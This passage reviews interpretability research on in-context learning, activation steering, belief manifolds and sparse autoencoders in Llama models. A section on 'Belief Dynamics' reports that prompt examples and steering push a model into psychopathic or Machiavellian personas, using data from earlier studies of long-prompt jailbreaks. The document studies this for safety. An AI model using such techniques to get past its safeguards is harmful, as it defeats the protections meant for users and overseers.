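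*Why Larger Models Learn More* explains the effect of width in more detail. In Huang and colleagues' simplified model, a network of width N learns the N features with the highest "utility", which is how often a task appears multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. Suppose one task makes up 85 percent of the data and another 15 percent, and each has features that contribute 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The common task's utilities are about 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's highest is 0.15. A network of width two therefore learns only features of the common task, and only a network of width three or more learns any feature of the rare one. Training the narrow network for longer doesn't change this, and in the researchers' simulations, training for up to ten times as long brought no further improvement.

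To test whether forgetting was the cause, they kept the total number of rare examples the same and changed only their spacing. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained what they learned and added to it.

They then tried the same on language models, using ordinary words, each assigned a hidden value from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to indicate whether the first of two words had the lower value. Wider gaps between batches again led to higher loss. The larger models also did well on pairs of words they hadn't seen together, so they had learned the hidden order and not just the pairs.

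In this work, a better memory helps a network generalize, whereas in the 2025 experiments, extra width led networks to abandon the general rule sooner. The two findings are compatible because the rules differ in complexity. For urns, the general rule is a simple count, and extra capacity mainly helps a network store the list of training urns. The hidden order of 100 words is a complicated rule, and a small model doesn't retain enough of its practice to learn it. So the finding that larger models memorize more doesn't imply that they generalize worse.

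Huang and colleagues' simplified network is also given the identity of its task, so it doesn't have to infer the task from a prompt, and the results don't directly test the 2025 theory. In an appendix, they ask whether models learn very common tasks in the opposite order, moving from a general rule to memorization, and cite the 2025 paper as a reason to look into it. They didn't test very large models or models trained far beyond the usual amount of data. They also point out that adding examples of a rare task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

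### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues called the general strategy non-Bayesian because a Bayesian learner whose prior is the list of training tasks would use that list, and their networks didn't. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether the strategy is Bayesian depends on the prior. A Bayesian learner that starts out strongly favouring simple strategies will generalize until the evidence for memorizing outweighs that preference.

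Rational analysis is often criticized for letting the analyst pick a convenient prior, and that criticism applies here too. It is weaker in this case because a single form of prior predicts when hundreds of networks switch strategy. This defense would be stronger if β had been determined independently of the fit.

The two groups also disagree on a factual question, whether task diversity has a real threshold above which further training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Raventós and colleagues argue that it does. In their smaller networks, with up to about 1,000 tasks, the number of training steps before a network came closest to that solution grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. With more tasks, the networks were still getting closer after 2 million steps.

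According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the threshold is just the point at which the crossover takes longer than anyone has trained a network. They found that regression networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but faster towards the memorizing one. That undercuts the earlier argument, which measured only the distance to the general solution. However, both task counts are far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues reported, which was about 2,900 tasks for their smaller networks and above 16,000 for their larger ones. The networks that stalled partway also make it less certain that every network would eventually memorize. The claim that there is no real threshold is therefore plausible but unproven.

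Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, cite Wurgaft and Lubana's paper among the experimental evidence that in-context learning implements Bayesian inference. They don't test its formula, but they find that diversity plays a similar role in a simplified transformer trained on regression. When the inputs had the same statistical structure in every prompt, the network built that structure into its weights and failed when the structure changed, but when the structure varied between prompts, it learned a more general procedure. They derived this from the equations of training, without assuming a prior over strategies.

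### Other explanations of the same switch

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reached a very similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They tracked regression networks' predictions during training and found that, at intermediate task diversity, the predictions first moved towards the general solution and then towards the memorized one. They too explain this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity that shifts as training continues.

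Carroll and colleagues take their measure of complexity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Roughly, a solution is simple if a large region of possible weights produces it. This suits neural networks better than the length of a compressed program, since it reflects what is easy for a particular network to implement. But Wurgaft and colleagues point out that one can measure it only on an actual network, not on an ideal predictor, so Carroll and colleagues couldn't calculate in advance when the switch would come. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that measures of this kind could improve their own theory.

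A preference for simplicity may also follow from the training objective. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, start from prequential coding, a method of compressing data. A model trained on all the earlier items predicts each new one, and the worse the prediction, the more bits the item takes to encode. Simple models need little data to become accurate, so they use fewer bits in total. The next-token loss over a prompt is a sum of the same kind, so training a network to lower it favours in-context learning that is both accurate and simple. This may be the source of the prior that Wurgaft and colleagues assume, but it doesn't explain when a network should switch from one strategy to the other.

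In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report the results that are hardest to reconcile with a theory of two separate, competing strategies. They trained two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters and examined their circuits. The strategy that eventually dominated was a hybrid that used the network's memory of which label goes with which character, but only if that label also appeared in the prompt. This hybrid and the earlier, general strategy shared the network's second layer, and the switch between them took place in the first.

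The two strategies also helped each other. A network trained on data that only the general strategy could solve was slow to learn, but giving it a second layer taken from a network that was learning the hybrid let the general strategy emerge. In Wurgaft and Lubana's formula, the odds depend only on each predictor's own loss and complexity, so neither can help the other develop.

Wurgaft and colleagues consider such accounts complementary to theirs. Studies of circuits show how a particular network switches, but the same switch happens in Wurgaft's urn networks, which have only one layer and never form the circuit that Singh's group studied, so a theory of what the settings have in common has to be more abstract. One of Singh's results fits the formula well. Singh and colleagues made the general strategy last by using exactly the same image in the examples and in the question. That makes copying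 a label from the prompt more reliable, which should reduce the advantage of memory, ΔL, and a smaller ΔL delays the crossover.

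## Studies of beliefs and concepts inside trained language models

Since late 2025, Wurgaft has mainly studied how models already trained by companies, especially Meta's Llama models, represent beliefs and concepts in their activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and study where the points for related ideas lie. Many assume that each concept has its own direction in this space, so that moving a point along a "happiness" direction makes the model's text happier. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Belief Dynamics* relies on it, while most of the other papers in this section argue that it is often too simple.

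### Prompts and steering in one equation

In activation steering, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer pushes the model towards one of the two behaviours. Examples in the prompt can have the same effect, and Bigelow and colleagues argue that both methods work by changing how strongly the model believes in a concept.

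They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were things it would say, and measured how often its answers matched a given persona. Three of the five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which come from data that earlier researchers had used to study the use of long prompts to get past a model's safeguards. The other two were forms of nihilism. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the rest, so a model couldn't score well just by favouring one word, as it could in the modus tollens task.

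The log-odds that the model answers as the persona would are

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

- b is the log prior odds, before any steering or examples.
- m is the strength of the steering, and a sets how much effect each unit of it has.
- N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ and α set how quickly their evidence adds up.

The last term has the same form as in the 2025 theory of training, but there N counted training steps.

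As an example with invented numbers, let b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, 16 examples contribute √16 = 4, which cancels the prior, so the persona's answer has a probability of 50 percent. Steering with a strength of 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, so four examples are enough to reach 50 percent. The table shows the probability of the persona's answer.

| Examples in prompt | Steering −1 | No steering | Steering +1 |
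|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same amount of steering adds about 10 percentage points when the prompt has no examples and 38 when it has 16. Near the tipping point, a small change in either the prompt or the steering can therefore have a large effect.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters for each persona, using 25 different numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths. The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a mean correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. It also predicted how many examples the model would need to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size, and for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. As with the small transformers, the held-out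 predictions were mostly interpolation.

The close fit is good evidence that the two effects add up on the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because the equation would be the same if steering instead acted like a fixed amount of extra evidence.

The equation also holds only over a limited range. With strong enough steering, the answers drifted towards chance, however many examples the prompt contained. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on the smaller model phi-4-mini. The equation describes averages over many prompts better than it describes individual prompts.

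Bigelow and colleagues say that these sudden shifts could matter for AI safety, and that predicting them may be essential for controlling language models. Researchers must first fit the equation to a particular model and behaviour, so they couldn't use it to predict shifts in a behaviour they hadn't thought to test.

### The shape of a belief

Sarfati and colleagues studied the activations underlying a model's belief in a setting where they knew the right answer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so the researchers could compare its full predicted distribution for the next number with the true one. The two matched closely after about 100 numbers.

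They then collected activations for bell curves with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The activations lay along a smooth curve, with neighbouring means next to each other. Varying the standard deviation instead gave another curve. Researchers call a curve or surface like this a representation manifold. The curve is like a mountain road, where one number gives your position even though the road bends through three dimensions.

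The researchers used linear probes to read the model's belief from its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained nine probes, one for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and took the mean whose probe scored highest as the answer. This answer was right 87 percent of the time at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. They could also construct a probe for 350 from the probes for neighbouring means, without further training. But probes that could tell 300 from 350 were worse at telling higher means apart, so no single direction represented "a higher mean" everywhere. The probes recover the mean the model has settled on, but a posterior also includes how uncertain the model is about that mean.

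In another test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean soon followed, while its predictions spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A Bayesian observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would have adapted far more slowly, still putting the mean at about 336 after 100 of the new numbers. The model isn't that kind of observer, but a Bayesian observer who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly. When the mean kept switching back and forth, the model adapted faster each time.

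The researchers also steered the model's belief, starting from activations for a mean of 300 and trying to move the model to 500. Going halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 gave the right mean but much too wide a spread, because that point lies off the manifold. Moving along the bent line kept the spread close to 100. Steering with the probes instead of the activations kept the right spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

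Similar manifolds appeared in other Llama models and in two other model families. But all the tests used numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues point out that such continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language.

### Steering along a curve

*Manifold Steering* extends the comparison to words. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. They did the same for months, which also formed a loop, and for letters and ages, which formed open curves.

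Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a model is steered from Monday to Thursday. The midpoint of the straight line between them is close to the centre, between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so no day stands out. The midpoint of the arc is about 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering along the arc should therefore take the model through the days in order, while steering along the straight line takes it through activations that it rarely or never produces on its own.

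In the experiments, steering along the curve moved probability steadily from each day to the next. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call "teleportation", and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities and calculated how far the steered outputs strayed from it. On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with straight-line steering as with curved steering. For weekdays, the scores were 0.93 for the straight line and 0.34 for the curve.

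They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of natural outputs and using an optimizer to find activations that would produce it. These activations followed the bend of the original manifold better than a straight line did, but imperfectly, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages.

Both steering paths end at the same activation, so the choice between them matters only if steering stops partway. The researchers also give the curved method more information by specifying the location and order of every day in between. A path made of short straight lines from each day to the next would probably do nearly as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that steering should stay close to a model's usual activations than that it needs to follow a smooth curve.

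This may also explain why steering along a straight line worked well in *Belief Dynamics* up to a certain distance. A straight line stays close to a gentle curve for a short distance before moving away from it.

The researchers found the same contrast in two different settings. In one, a prompt listed words in the order of a random walk on an invented 5 × 5 grid. Steering along the fitted surface could change the model's position in one dimension of the grid without changing the other. In the other setting, they trained a small video model to predict the movements of a car in a valley. Straight steering produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination, while curved steering moved the car smoothly up the hill. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances in the video model's activations and in its outputs, but this is weaker evidence than the decoded images because they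 calculated the "outputs" in this setting from the activations.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the main problem in controlling a model through its activations is finding the right geometry rather than the right direction. So far they have shown this only for concepts with a known order, in tasks where the concept itself is the answer. They leave refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion for future work. These concepts matter more for safety, but nobody knows in advance whether they have a shape or what it would be.

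### Arithmetic and stories

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), on which Wurgaft is fourth of 12 authors, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the model's activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually gave the sum from the month question. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there, did most of the adding, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. The model's activations reliably arranged the answers in a circle only from about layer 22, which fits with *Manifold Steering*, whose experiments used layer 28. The circle can therefore control which month the model names even if the model didn't use it to calculate the answer.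 The researchers tested only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a belief manifold to ordinary text. Wurgaft is the third of eight authors. After each sentence of a story, the researchers had a model rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The ratings traced a path through a space with only a few dimensions, as did the model's activations, and steering towards an emotion shifted the path. Emotions that were close in the ratings were also close in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92, though this is based on only 15 pairs of emotions. The arrangement also resembled a standard psychological map of human emotions, which places them by how pleasant and how intense they are.

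### A criticism of sparse autoencoders

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding concepts without choosing them in advance. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Most z's are zero. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the use of too many features. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize, such as "French" or "legal language".

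In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption in standard autoencoders that the features present at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens. The assumption follows from the penalty for using features, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. If you read the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior, adding these terms means multiplying the tokens' probabilities, as you would for independent events. In language, nearby tokens are related, since a passage about Harry Potter stays about Harry Potter for many tokens. The researchers found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. Activations also became more complex as a text went on, whereas a standard autoencoder's prior implies that about the same number of features is needed throughout.

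Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part grouped the words of a story by event, while standard autoencoders mostly grouped identical words together. It also did better on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. The method reconstructed the activations only about as well as the best standard autoencoders, so its advantage was in how it organized the information. A method designed to use context is also likely to do well on tests of context. Wurgaft is ninth of the paper's 16 authors.

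*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), on which Wurgaft is sixth of 14 authors, challenges the assumption that each concept has a single direction. An autoencoder could represent a curved manifold neatly by using a small group of features to describe the whole curve together, or by having each feature cover its own stretch. The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found an untidy mixture of the two, which they call dilution, where many overlapping features each described part of a curve. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone looking at only one of these features wouldn't realize that it was part of a representation of time, and steering with it could push the model off the manifold.

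In the same paper, Bhalla and colleagues also defend sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder reconstructs activations accurately, the curve must still be there, spread across its features. They argue that many of the tool's reported failures come from reading features one at a time, and note that others have used it to debug deployed models and find possible biological markers of disease. They also recovered some curves by grouping features according to which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. These included known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

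The reply makes a convincing case for keeping the tool, but a weaker one for trusting it to find concepts nobody has looked for. The researchers compared ways of grouping features using only nine features from three known concepts, and they call grouping an unreliable stopgap until someone builds a tool that looks for curves directly.
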